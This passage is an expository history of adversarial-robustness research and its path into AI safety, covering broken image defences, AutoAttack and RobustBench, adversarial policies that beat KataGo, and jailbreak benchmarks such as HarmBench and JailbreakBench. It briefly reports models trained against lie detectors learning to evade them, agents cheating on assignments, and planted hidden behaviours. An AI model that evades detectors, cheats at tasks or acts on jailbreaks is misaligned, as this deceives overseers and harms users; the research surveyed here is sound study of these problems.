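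The thermometer paper's own results had included a warning sign. Adversarial examples made using a different model had reduced accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full knowledge of the defence had left it at 80%. An attacker who knows more can always do at least as well, so the second attack must have been failing for some technical reason. Athalye and colleagues listed other signs of the same problem, such as random guessing finding adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses, or the attack failing even with no limit on the size of the change.

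Only the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a closely related defence survived. Wong and Kolter remarked that many of that year's defence papers had been broken before the conference finished reviewing them.

Tramèr and colleagues estimated that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020. They attacked thirteen defences from this period of more careful testing, all from three leading conferences, and broke every one. They had chosen the papers to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how many defences fail in general, but they published their findings on every defence they had initially selected.

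Existing tools were enough to break the thirteen defences, and the designers had missed the weaknesses mostly because of how they ran their tests. Many had taken an attack that broke an earlier defence and applied it to their own without asking what needed to change. Others had stopped the attack after too few steps, or had given it a goal that did not correspond to a successful attack. The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than those the designers had tried.

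One example is a network that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Even a tiny change to the picture alters which signals survive, so the loss jumps up and down and the gradient at any one point is useless to an attacker. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the picture, and accuracy fell to 0.16%, which showed that the added component had removed the protection adversarial training gives by itself.

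Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise and measuring how much the classifier's scores changed. It caught 71.4% of attacks in its designers' tests. Common attacks produce pictures that are either unusually close to the border between two labels or classified with unusual confidence, and the detector picked up both signs. To avoid them, the new attack altered a picture until the classifier gave it the same scores as an ordinary picture from another class. Once the attack also allowed for the noise, the detector caught none of the altered pictures, while still flagging some unaltered ones by mistake.

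Mądry co-wrote that study with Florian Tramèr, Carlini and Wieland Brendel. So by 2020 Mądry, the best-known builder of defences, was working with Carlini, the best-known breaker of them. The four researchers offered their attacks to the designers of each of the thirteen defences before publication. Twelve teams agreed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

### A standard test, and slower progress

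Few readers of a new defence paper had the skill or the time to attack it as Tramèr and colleagues had done. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a test that anyone could run without adjusting it. It combines four attacks, two of which are versions of projected gradient descent that set their step size automatically. These two begin with large steps and check at intervals whether at least three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss. If not, they halve the step size and restart from the best point so far.

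The second version also uses a different loss, to avoid a problem that had affected several papers. If a network is extremely confident, its loss is so close to zero that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and the attack can't follow it. Dividing all the network's scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing any labels. Croce and Hein designed a loss that such rescaling does not affect. Their third attack looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the label, and the fourth doesn't use gradients.

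Croce and Hein ran the test on over 50 models from 35 papers. They measured lower accuracy than the published figure for all but two models, and for all but one with a version of the test that used slightly more computation. For 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points.

AutoAttack seems to contradict Tramèr and colleagues, who said that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Croce and Hein avoided the conflict by presenting it as the minimum that a defence should survive. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the public leaderboard that followed, admitted only models that a standard attack can test fairly. It excluded models that have no usable gradient, behave randomly or run an optimisation for each picture, the same three features that had misled people in 2018. It also listed the result of any outside attack that did better than its own.

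The leaderboard's rules biased its sample of defences. The rule against randomness, for example, excludes randomised smoothing, although that method comes with a proof. Croce and colleagues accepted this and said they would loosen the rules if reliable tests for such models appeared. On balance they were probably right, since researchers could not have learned which ideas worked from a leaderboard full of inflated scores.

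The best score on the leaderboard rose by about six points a year up to 2021 and by roughly half as much a year afterwards. The main contest uses the 2017 CIFAR-10 threat model, which allows changes of at most 8 steps per colour value. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives 44% as the score of Mądry's original network and 71% as the best in 2023. The record had reached 66.56% in March 2021 with a model from DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 models, all published by 2024, and the best of them scores 75.28%.

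In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini recalled that the chart had made him optimistic in 2020. A straight line through the early results would have reached about 90% by the time of his talk. Instead, the field had published about nine thousand papers and, in his view, made very limited progress on one small problem.

More computing power is unlikely to close the gap. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. Their best model scored 74%, a record at the time, after training on 300 million artificial pictures (CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 training pictures). They estimated that matching human performance by scaling up the same methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips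 of the day.

Their curves also flatten out near 90%, and people scored about the same in a small test. About a tenth of the attacked pictures no longer looked like what their labels said, such as a "horse" that people did not see as a horse. Some of the distance between 75% and 100% is therefore a fault in the contest, because a classifier should not be expected to match a label that people reject. The remaining gap of about 15 points is a real shortfall on a task that a child can do.

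Robust models also still do worse on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models with the same or similar networks given standard training and found that robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate, close to the 7.9 in the 2017 experiment. The most robust model classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best model with standard training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* adds that adversarial training scales poorly to larger models.

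### Where the laboratories' members went

The link to AI safety is best documented for Mądry's group. Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with AI risk, recommended $1.43 million over three years for Mądry's research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". Catherine Olsson, who had helped to run the bird-or-bicycle contest, was one of the two people who investigated the grant.

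Mądry later went to OpenAI, where two of his doctoral students also took jobs. Saachi Jain, whose doctorate was on how models represent data and the biases that result, a subject closely related to adversarial examples, leads the company's safety training team. Hadi Salman had a more direct background in robustness, having worked on it for two years at Microsoft Research before a doctorate on robust and reliable machine learning. Salman is now a research lead at OpenAI and describes the work as advancing the frontier of large language models, which is general model development rather than safety.

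Dimitris Tsipras, who wrote the 2017 paper with four others, is harder to classify. A 2020 fellowship profile, Facebook Research's *Dimitris Tsipras*, said that Tsipras's doctoral work centred on adversarial robustness, and dblp, a bibliography of computer science, lists the resulting 2021 MIT thesis, *Learning Through the Lens of Robustness*. The publication list *Dimitris Tsipras* then shows a turn to language models, including contributions to a large evaluation of them in 2023 and to OpenAI's *o1 System Card* in 2024. A system card reports how a company tested a model for safety before release, but being named on one does not show whether a person tested the model or built it, so Tsipras may belong with either Jain or Salman.

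Aleksandar Makelov, another of the five, changed subject more clearly. After a 2023 paper on backdoors, hidden triggers planted in a model through its training data, Makelov published several papers in 2024 on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine-learning papers, lists the work in the same order. Two of the interpretability papers examine whether popular methods reveal what they appear to, including one on an "illusion" that arises when researchers try to locate a piece of information inside a network. Athalye and colleagues had asked the same kind of question about defences. Many people count interpretability as safety research, and on that view Makelov moved into safety by topic, regardless of employer.

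Shibani Santurkar completed a doctorate with Mądry and Nir Shavit, then did postdoctoral work at Stanford with Liang and others, which included measuring whose opinions language models reflect. Santurkar's stated interests are tools that work reliably in the real world and the consequences when they fail. Open Philanthropy also supported this research with an early-career grant. The funding suggests a connection with safety, but the research seems closer to the reliability work the MIT group had always done, applied to a new kind of model.

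Among the Stanford and Berkeley researchers, Steinhardt had co-written the 2016 safety agenda before working on certificates, so he did not come to safety through robustness. Carlini ended up at an AI developer, while Tramèr stayed in universities. Edoardo Debenedetti, who shared lead authorship of RobustBench with three others, also stayed in universities at first and had moved from EPFL in Lausanne to ETH Zurich by 2023.

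These researchers' careers more often include work with OpenAI than work on safety. Mądry, Jain and Salman all worked at OpenAI, and Tsipras contributed to one of its system cards. Kolter stayed a professor at Carnegie Mellon but took a safety role on OpenAI's board. A shared supervisor and OpenAI's hiring may explain this pattern as well as anything in the research does.

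## 2018 to 2024: robustness researchers who founded safety organisations

Three robustness researchers with ties to the University of California, Berkeley, later founded non-profit safety organisations. Dan Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, and Jacob Steinhardt co-founded Transluce. Hendrycks and Gleave took their doctorates at Berkeley, and Steinhardt worked on certified defences at Stanford before becoming a professor at Berkeley. Steinhardt was one of Hendrycks's two doctoral advisers, according to a conference biography, SCAI's *Dr Dan Hendrycks*.

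### Hendrycks and failures without an attacker

Hendrycks had settled on AI safety before he began his doctorate. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, he recalled wanting in 2016 to write one ordinary machine-learning paper "before I get into the safety stuff", to show that he could learn the basics. In the first week of an internship he came up with GELU, a smoother version of the rule for how much signal each unit of a network passes on. Leading language models still use it or a close variant. He said he had worked on safety ever since. According to the encyclopedia article *Dan Hendrycks*, he received his bachelor's degree in 2018 and credits a programme run by 80,000 Hours for his choice of career.

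His best-known early work is about models that fail when nobody is attacking them. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) remarked that many researchers had come to use "robustness" to mean adversarial robustness alone. Speech-recognition researchers, by contrast, worried more about street noise and background chatter. If f is a classifier, x a picture, y its correct label and c a corruption drawn from a collection C of common ones, the two ideas are

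$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\Pr\left(f(c(x))=y\right)\right]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_{\|d\|\le\varepsilon}\Pr\left(f(x+d)=y\right)$$

The left-hand expression is the classifier's average accuracy over common kinds of damage, and the right-hand one is its accuracy under the worst small perturbation. A classifier can have high average accuracy and still have zero accuracy in the worst case.

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to measure average-case robustness. They damaged ImageNet's validation photographs in 15 ways: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and changed brightness) and four digital faults such as pixelation. Each corruption has five levels of severity, giving 75 damaged versions of every photograph. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions because the benchmark was meant to test how well a network handles types of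 damage that were not in its training data.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hard ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, which many later networks had overtaken. If E is the error rate on corruption c at severity s, the score is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

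If a network's five error rates for fog add up to 200 percentage points and AlexNet's add up to 250, the network's score for fog is 80%. Its final score is the average of its scores for all 15 corruptions. The first version of the work, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), used the same formula.

ResNet-50 got 23.9% of undamaged pictures wrong, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%, so it made a little over half as many errors. On damaged pictures it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, a score of 76.7%. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a score that counts only the errors the damage adds. By that measure, robustness had stayed about the same or become slightly worse despite years of progress in image recognition.

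They also tested a defence against adversarial examples. Attackers had already bypassed it, but it still made a network's answers considerably steadier under ordinary small changes, such as a slight tilt of the camera.

Four months later, *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a dataset of unaltered photographs. They are "adversarial" only because the researchers picked ones that models get wrong. To collect dragonfly images, for example, the researchers downloaded 81,413 pictures from iNaturalist, a website where people post and label photographs of wildlife. They deleted every picture that either of two ResNet-50 networks classified correctly, or for which either network gave the right answer more than 15% confidence. That left 8,925 pictures. They then limited how often the same misclassification could appear, which left 1,452, and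 chose 80 clear ones by hand.

The finished collection has 7,500 pictures in 200 classes. The team chose pictures that would defeat ResNet-50, so that network's failure on them is uninformative, but DenseNet-121, which was not used to select them, also classified only about 2% correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of normal photographs from the same classes right, and the team estimated that its own graduate students scored about 90% on the hard ones. Classifiers labelled pictures of a swimming alligator variously as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

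The 2% accuracy on ImageNet-A is a poor guide to how often a classifier fails in normal use, because the team removed the easy pictures. It does show that different networks share weaknesses. Adversarial training, the most reliable defence against small perturbations, lowered accuracy on the dataset. Ten times as much training data raised accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and better network designs helped more.

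### An agenda with robustness as one part of four

In 2021 Hendrycks and Steinhardt joined two researchers from industry, Nicholas Carlini at Google and John Schulman at OpenAI, to set out what safety researchers should work on. Schulman and Steinhardt had both helped to write the 2016 paper on concrete problems. The new agenda, by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, has four parts:

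| Problem | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Withstand attackers and rare events | A malware detector that attackers cannot evade |
| Monitoring | Detect misuse, misplaced confidence and hidden functions | Finding a face-recognition system that admits anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery |
| Alignment | Make models pursue human values that are hard to specify | Building human values into a system's objective |
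| Systemic safety | Reduce dangers in how people and institutions handle AI | Using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks |

Like Gilmer and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues objected to the small-perturbation rule. They encouraged work on attacks that people can see and on attacks the defender has not foreseen. They also set a standard for robustness above human performance, because the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic showed that groups of people also cope badly with rare disasters.

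The four researchers argued for starting safety work early. A report for the US Department of Defense had found that about three quarters of the decisions that most affect a system's safety are made early in its development. The designers of the internet did not plan for security, and others spent decades patching it. Some mistakes also take years to find. A nineteenth-century proof of the four-colour theorem passed review and went unchallenged for years before someone found the flaw. The researchers also did not expect companies to take enough care unprompted. They cited Boeing, which cut corners on the 737 MAX to keep up with a competitor, and two crashes killed 346 people.

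*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts the 2021 agenda with the 2016 paper, which concentrated on alignment and robustness, and notes that the 2021 agenda also covers monitoring and the wider system around a model. The 2021 agenda is also more open about its purpose, since its definition of the field emphasises long-term risks, a phrase that would have been out of place in a paper on robustness to fog and blur.

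### The Center for AI Safety

Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco after finishing his doctorate. By 2023 it had more than a dozen employees, according to Time. It does research, tries to bring more people into the field and informs policymakers. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 500 people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

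The Center for AI Safety's research list, *CAIS AI Safety Research*, goes back to papers Hendrycks wrote before the centre existed and shows when his subject changed. Of the ten earliest technical papers, dated October 2016 to June 2020, seven are about robustness and three are about detecting unusual inputs. Justin Gilmer, a critic of the small-perturbation rule, co-wrote two of the ten. The next paper, from August 2020, is about teaching human values to language models. Later entries include HarmBench, a test of jailbreaks, and CheatBench (September 2026), which measures how often AI agents cheat at difficult assignments, for instance by finding hidden answers or copying another agent's work.

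These later tests partly follow ImageNet-C, which separated robustness from overall accuracy. A better classifier makes fewer mistakes on foggy pictures because it makes fewer mistakes on all pictures, so Hendrycks and Dietterich computed a separate score for how much the damage to the images increased its errors. The centre's 2025 honesty test, MASK, separates what a model knows from whether it lies about it. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. The centre also has a rule against research that improves safety only by making models more capable in general.

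Competition between developers, the subject of the Boeing example, became a larger part of Hendrycks's public work. In 2023 the centre's newsletter, which he edits, carried a warning that Elon Musk's new AI company, xAI, would intensify the race and leave less time for safety. Hendrycks then emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior employee there, to ask how the company planned to approach safety, and the exchange led to Hendrycks becoming its safety adviser. He told Time that the warning still stood, but that he expected xAI to become a leading developer and preferred to advise it. He took a salary of $1 a year and no equity. He still held the post in April 2025, according to another conference biography, SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025).

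On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, the Center for AI Safety attacked the company in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The centre's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), says the centre joined a coalition, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that it had led the statement and that more than 1,000 people had signed.

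The signatories are an odd mixture, including Nobel and Turing prize winners and a prominent advocate of faster AI development who uses the pseudonym Beff Jezos (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Thomas Dietterich, who built ImageNet-C with Hendrycks, signed, as did Babuschkin, who by then ran a different company. Carlini, a co-author of the 2021 agenda, had gone to work for Anthropic.

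One objection is that Hendrycks had advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic that was also building powerful AI. This is partly addressed in the statement's preamble, where Anthropic's rivals are acknowledged to be in the same race and Anthropic is singled out for presenting itself as a safety company. That is more a complaint about Anthropic's honesty than about its relative danger, and it doesn't settle whether xAI or any other company was safer.

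### Gleave and opponents that win by playing badly

Adam Gleave worked on agents, which are systems that act over time, such as players of a game. Earlier attacks on agents had altered the images they received, which a real attacker can seldom do. For example, a driver cannot change the pixels in another car's camera, but can steer their own car into its view.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, gave the attacker only that kind of power. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and an adversarial policy is one that an attacker trains to make a particular opponent perform badly. The victim's policy, π, stays fixed. If the game's next state depends on the present state s, the attacker's action a and the victim's action v through a rule T, the attacker faces

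$$T_{\text{attacker}}(s,a)=T(s,a,v),\qquad v\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)$$

The victim is now part of the environment, which turns a two-player contest into a one-player problem that standard trial-and-error training can handle. The attacker needs to play against the victim many times but doesn't need access to its internals.

In one test, a simulated humanoid runner tried to reach a finish line while another humanoid tried to block it. The runner had learned by playing against many earlier versions of its opponent. The adversarial blocker never stood up and fell to the ground in a contorted position, but the runner usually failed to get past. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues repeated the contest with a runner that could not see its opponent.

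| Blocker | Wins against a runner that sees it | Wins against a runner that cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | about 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against an ordinary blocker but became almost immune to the adversarial one. The adversary was therefore winning through what the runner saw, without physically stopping it. Strange behaviour alone did not explain the result, because blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time. The adversary had found particular postures that disrupted the runner, after less than 3% as much training as the runner had received.

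The attack did not work against every victim. In simulated sumo wrestling, a player that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it, but two others did better against it than against the best ordinary opponents.

Training the runner further against the adversary protected it from that adversary. When the team repeated the attack, they found a new adversary that won by physically getting in the runner's way. Gleave and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging, because it is closer to what a blocker should do, and they suggested that repeated rounds of such training might protect against a range of opponents.

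### KataGo

The simulated humanoids were not very good at their games, which might have explained their vulnerability. Gleave next targeted KataGo, which was too strong for that explanation to apply. It was the strongest publicly available program for Go, a board game in which players place stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo also learned by playing against itself, which ought to expose its weaknesses, and it searched ahead before each move. Search is measured in "visits", and KataGo plays at a superhuman level with as few as 64.

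In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary from scratch against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained against older versions of KataGo first, then moved on to stronger ones with more search as it began to win.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo, when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary then passed too while it was ahead on points under the rules that computers use. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and attacked again.

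The second adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, which KataGo did not predict. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo used 10 million search visits per move. Training it took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Yet the adversary played Go poorly enough to lose to amateurs. The strategy also worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

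Wang and colleagues picked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They concluded that making systems more capable would not by itself make them robust.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained the ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), which Gleave co-authored, tested this defence and two others. The second defence trained KataGo over nine rounds, in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat the adversary. The third replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board through small neighbouring patches, with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness.

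| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
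| Vision transformer | Original attack with further training | 65,536 | 78% |

The program trained on ring positions defended well against the original adversary, and the separately trained adversary in the table won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits. However, most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. A novice can learn to avoid all of these variations from one explanation, but the programs did not generalise from one shape of ring to the next.

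Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. They thought a Go program might become fully robust if finding attacks took so little computing that researchers could train it against a very large number. Go is also a favourable case for defence, since the attacker can make only legal moves and the program is far better than any human. Tseng and colleagues expected open-ended tasks to be harder.

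### FAR.AI

Most of the people who attacked KataGo worked at FAR.AI, which Gleave had co-founded in July 2022, a few months before the first paper came out. He had studied under Stuart Russell at Berkeley and, according to his staff biography, worked at DeepMind with Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving, both known for alignment research.

FAR.AI's stated purpose, as Pour summarised it in *Scaling AI safety research*, was to do research that needs too many resources for a university but is not ready for a company. The Go work is an example, since one of the 2024 adversaries alone took the equivalent of about 1,400 days of computing on a single graphics chip. By December 2023, the organisation had 12 full-time staff, had produced 13 papers and ran a shared office for 40 people working on safety, according to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023). It later announced plans for a governance team and more than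 20 fellowships a year in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

Gleave has since moved from games to language models and deception. In 2025 he and his colleagues trained models against lie detectors. Depending on the conditions, the models either became more honest or learned to evade the detector, much as some image networks had learned to resist only the attack used in training. In another project, researchers build models with hidden harmful behaviour and then develop tools to find and remove it. *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* compares this to ordinary practice in computer security.

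### Steinhardt and Transluce

Of these researchers, Jacob Steinhardt made the least clear move from one field to the other, because he helped write the 2016 safety agenda as a doctoral student at Stanford, before his papers on certified defences. He then did postdoctoral research at OpenAI, according to LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt*, and later led a research group at Berkeley. He has also helped to organise workshops and reading groups on alignment, according to another biography, SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025). At Berkeley he co-wrote several of Hendrycks's papers, including ImageNet-A and MMLU, a widely used test of language models' general knowledge.

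In 2024 Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched Transluce, a laboratory that builds tools for inspecting AI systems. In their founding letter, they gave two main reasons. The first was that companies should not be the main judges of whether their own models are safe, because they have a commercial interest in the answer. The second was that people cannot inspect such large systems by hand, so they need AI tools to do much of the inspection. They planned to publish their tools, let outsiders check them on openly available models, and then take them to companies and governments.

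One early user described trying such a tool on a language model that counted no r's in "berry". The tool showed that units associated with Indian cities and currency were active, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed those units, the model correctly counted two. This is one anecdote about a trivial mistake, but it illustrates what Steinhardt and Schwettmann mean by understanding a failure as well as recording it.

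The letter doesn't mention adversarial examples, but some of the laboratory's later work is close to them. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page, describes a Transluce project that looks for bad behaviour too rare to show up in ordinary tests and puts a lower bound on how often it happens. Attacks on classifiers give the same kind of one-sided result.

### Whether safety came first

All three may have been safety researchers who took up robustness because universities already accepted it as a subject. The order of events mostly fits. Hendrycks says that he had chosen safety by 2016, and Steinhardt's safety agenda came before his certificates. The evidence for Gleave is circumstantial. According to Foresight Institute's *Adam Gleave*, during his doctorate he belonged to a safety group, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and had safety funding through a fellowship from Open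 Philanthropy. Hendrycks also had a fellowship from Open Philanthropy.

Their motive is harder to establish. None of the three gives academic respectability as a reason in these interviews, biographies and letters. Their early papers do use respectable language. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote about "safety-critical applications", and Gleave and colleagues wrote about self-driving cars and financial trading. Neither paper discusses losing control of AI. People being tactful about their real concern might well write this way, but so do most people writing for a machine-learning conference. If acceptance had been the main aim, the small-perturbation contest would have been the easier choice in 2019. Hendrycks and Gleave instead worked on unfamiliar conditions and on agents that face hostile opponents, which are closer to the concerns in the 2016 agenda.

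There is better evidence that the work changed their views about solutions. In 2019 Gleave and colleagues hoped that repeated training against adversaries would protect an agent. FAR.AI later published *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, which extended the worry about adversarial vulnerability to alignment proposals. In 2024 Gleave helped test the 2019 idea on Go, and the training did not protect the agent. Someone already worried about AI could come away from the KataGo work just as concerned overall but much less confident in the usual remedies.

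Hendrycks changed his approach too. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he contrasted training a model against many jailbreaks with finding the internal patterns that correspond to harmful content and stopping the model when they appear. His interviewer at The Cognitive Revolution said that the early image work had shown how hard robustness is to achieve, and that Hendrycks now favours several layers of protection because any one of them may fail. There is no comparable statement from Steinhardt. The reasons he gives for Transluce concern who should inspect AI systems, and he could have reached them without having worked on adversarial examples.

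## 2023 to 2025: jailbreaks bring robustness researchers to language models

Hendrycks, Gleave and Steinhardt were working on safety before chatbots became popular. Many other robustness researchers moved into safety in 2023, after companies had released chatbots to the public and trained them to refuse harmful requests.

### An old problem in a new form

When a developer trains a chatbot to refuse, the developer decides what the model should not produce, but the user chooses the input. Robustness researchers had studied the same arrangement with pictures for ten years. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, wrote jailbreaking as a search problem that closely resembles the search for an adversarial example:

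$$\text{find } d:\ \|d\|\le\varepsilon,\ f(x+d)\ne y\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{find } P:\ \mathrm{Judge}(M(P),\,G)=\text{true}$$

The left-hand side is the usual search for a small change d to a picture x that makes the classifier f miss the correct label y. On the right, an attacker searches for any prompt P that makes the language model M give an answer that a judge rates as fulfilling a harmful goal G. The right-hand problem has no limit ε and no correct label y, and researchers spent most of their effort finding a substitute for y.

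Two papers in the summer of 2023 connected adversarial robustness with AI alignment. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that existing text attacks were too weak to show whether a chatbot was robust, but that chatbots that also accept images were easy to attack. A month later, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) found a way to generate jailbreaks automatically, some of which also worked on several companies' public chatbots.

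Many of the researchers behind these papers were already known for their work on adversarial robustness. Florian Tramèr co-wrote the first paper, Zico Kolter co-wrote the second, and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote both.

Carlini and colleagues studied adversarial inputs mainly to learn how a chatbot behaves in the worst case, whether or not a real attacker exists. They also noted that some alignment researchers see advanced models as a threat to humanity's survival. If those researchers are right, a single attack that misaligned such a model could be devastating. Carlini and colleagues did not endorse that view, and said that existing models had practical security problems either way.

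According to Zou and colleagues, developers almost never use the best defences for image models, because they require more computing, reduce accuracy and stop only a narrow class of attacks. If defences for chatbots had the same drawbacks, they thought, developers should consider alternatives to repairing models that can already produce harmful text.

### HarmBench

The early jailbreak papers were hard to compare. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine ways of testing attacks. One overlooked setting was the maximum length of the model's answer, and changing this alone could alter an attack's success rate by up to 30%.

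HarmBench, their common test, came from a team at the University of Illinois, the Center for AI Safety, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Microsoft that included Dan Hendrycks and Andy Zou. It contains 510 harmful behaviours for attackers to try to get from a model: 200 plain requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 that come with a background document and 110 that come with a picture. The team left out requests that many people would make for honest reasons, such as writing an encryption function, which is useful for both security software and ransomware.

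HarmBench's background documents make a request more specific, so a search engine is less likely to answer it. In a small check, one of the researchers searched Google for 20 behaviours from each of three collections. About half of the samples from the two older collections were easy to find, but none of HarmBench's document-based ones were.

An attack succeeds if the model clearly tries to do what the attacker wants, even if it does so badly. Code with errors counts, but a general discussion of the subject does not. This rule keeps a model's lack of ability from being mistaken for safety training. Copyright is an exception because an attempt to reproduce a song is hard to tell from a song in the same style, so the test checks whether the answer contains the original text.

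People cannot read every answer, so Mazeika and colleagues trained a language model to apply the rules. It agreed with human judgements 93% of the time, compared with 70% for an earlier method that searched answers for stock phrases of refusal. They also tested both methods on deliberately difficult cases, such as a random harmless paragraph unrelated to the request. The trained model judged 98% of these cases correctly, compared with 28% for the phrase search.

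In the first round of tests, the team ran 18 attacks against 33 models. No attack worked well against all the models, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones from the same family. The team also tried adversarial training, using attack prompts that it kept updating as the model changed. The attack used in training then succeeded 5.9% of the time against the trained model, compared with about 30% against the next most robust models. The improvement was smaller for attacks of a different kind, a weakness that adversarial training had also shown on images and in Go.

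### From RobustBench to JailbreakBench

Five of the eight people who built RobustBench, the leaderboard for image defences, were also among the twelve who built JailbreakBench. They were Francesco Croce, Maksym Andriushchenko, Vikash Sehwag, Edoardo Debenedetti and Nicolas Flammarion. The JailbreakBench team also included Eric Wong, who had worked on certified defences with Kolter, and Tramèr. Its members worked at the University of Pennsylvania, ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne and Sony AI.

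| Part | RobustBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Attacker knows the whole model and may change a picture by a fixed amount | Attacker may write a prompt of any length; each entry states how much access the attacker had |
| Test set | Standard pictures with known labels | 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics |
| Attacks | The same four for every model | Chosen by whoever submits the entry |
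| Stored for reuse | More than 80 defended models | Jailbreak prompts, with the answers and the verdicts |
| Test of success | The label is wrong | A language model judges the answer harmful |
| Leaderboard | Ranks models | Lists attacks and defences, on a website built from RobustBench's code |

JailbreakBench kept RobustBench's website format and its principle of a fixed, public test with little change, but not its threat model. Croce and colleagues had limited how attackers could change a picture. Those limits have no equivalent for the wording of a prompt, so Chao and colleagues accepted prompts of any length, though they forbade attackers to alter the developer's standing instructions to the model.

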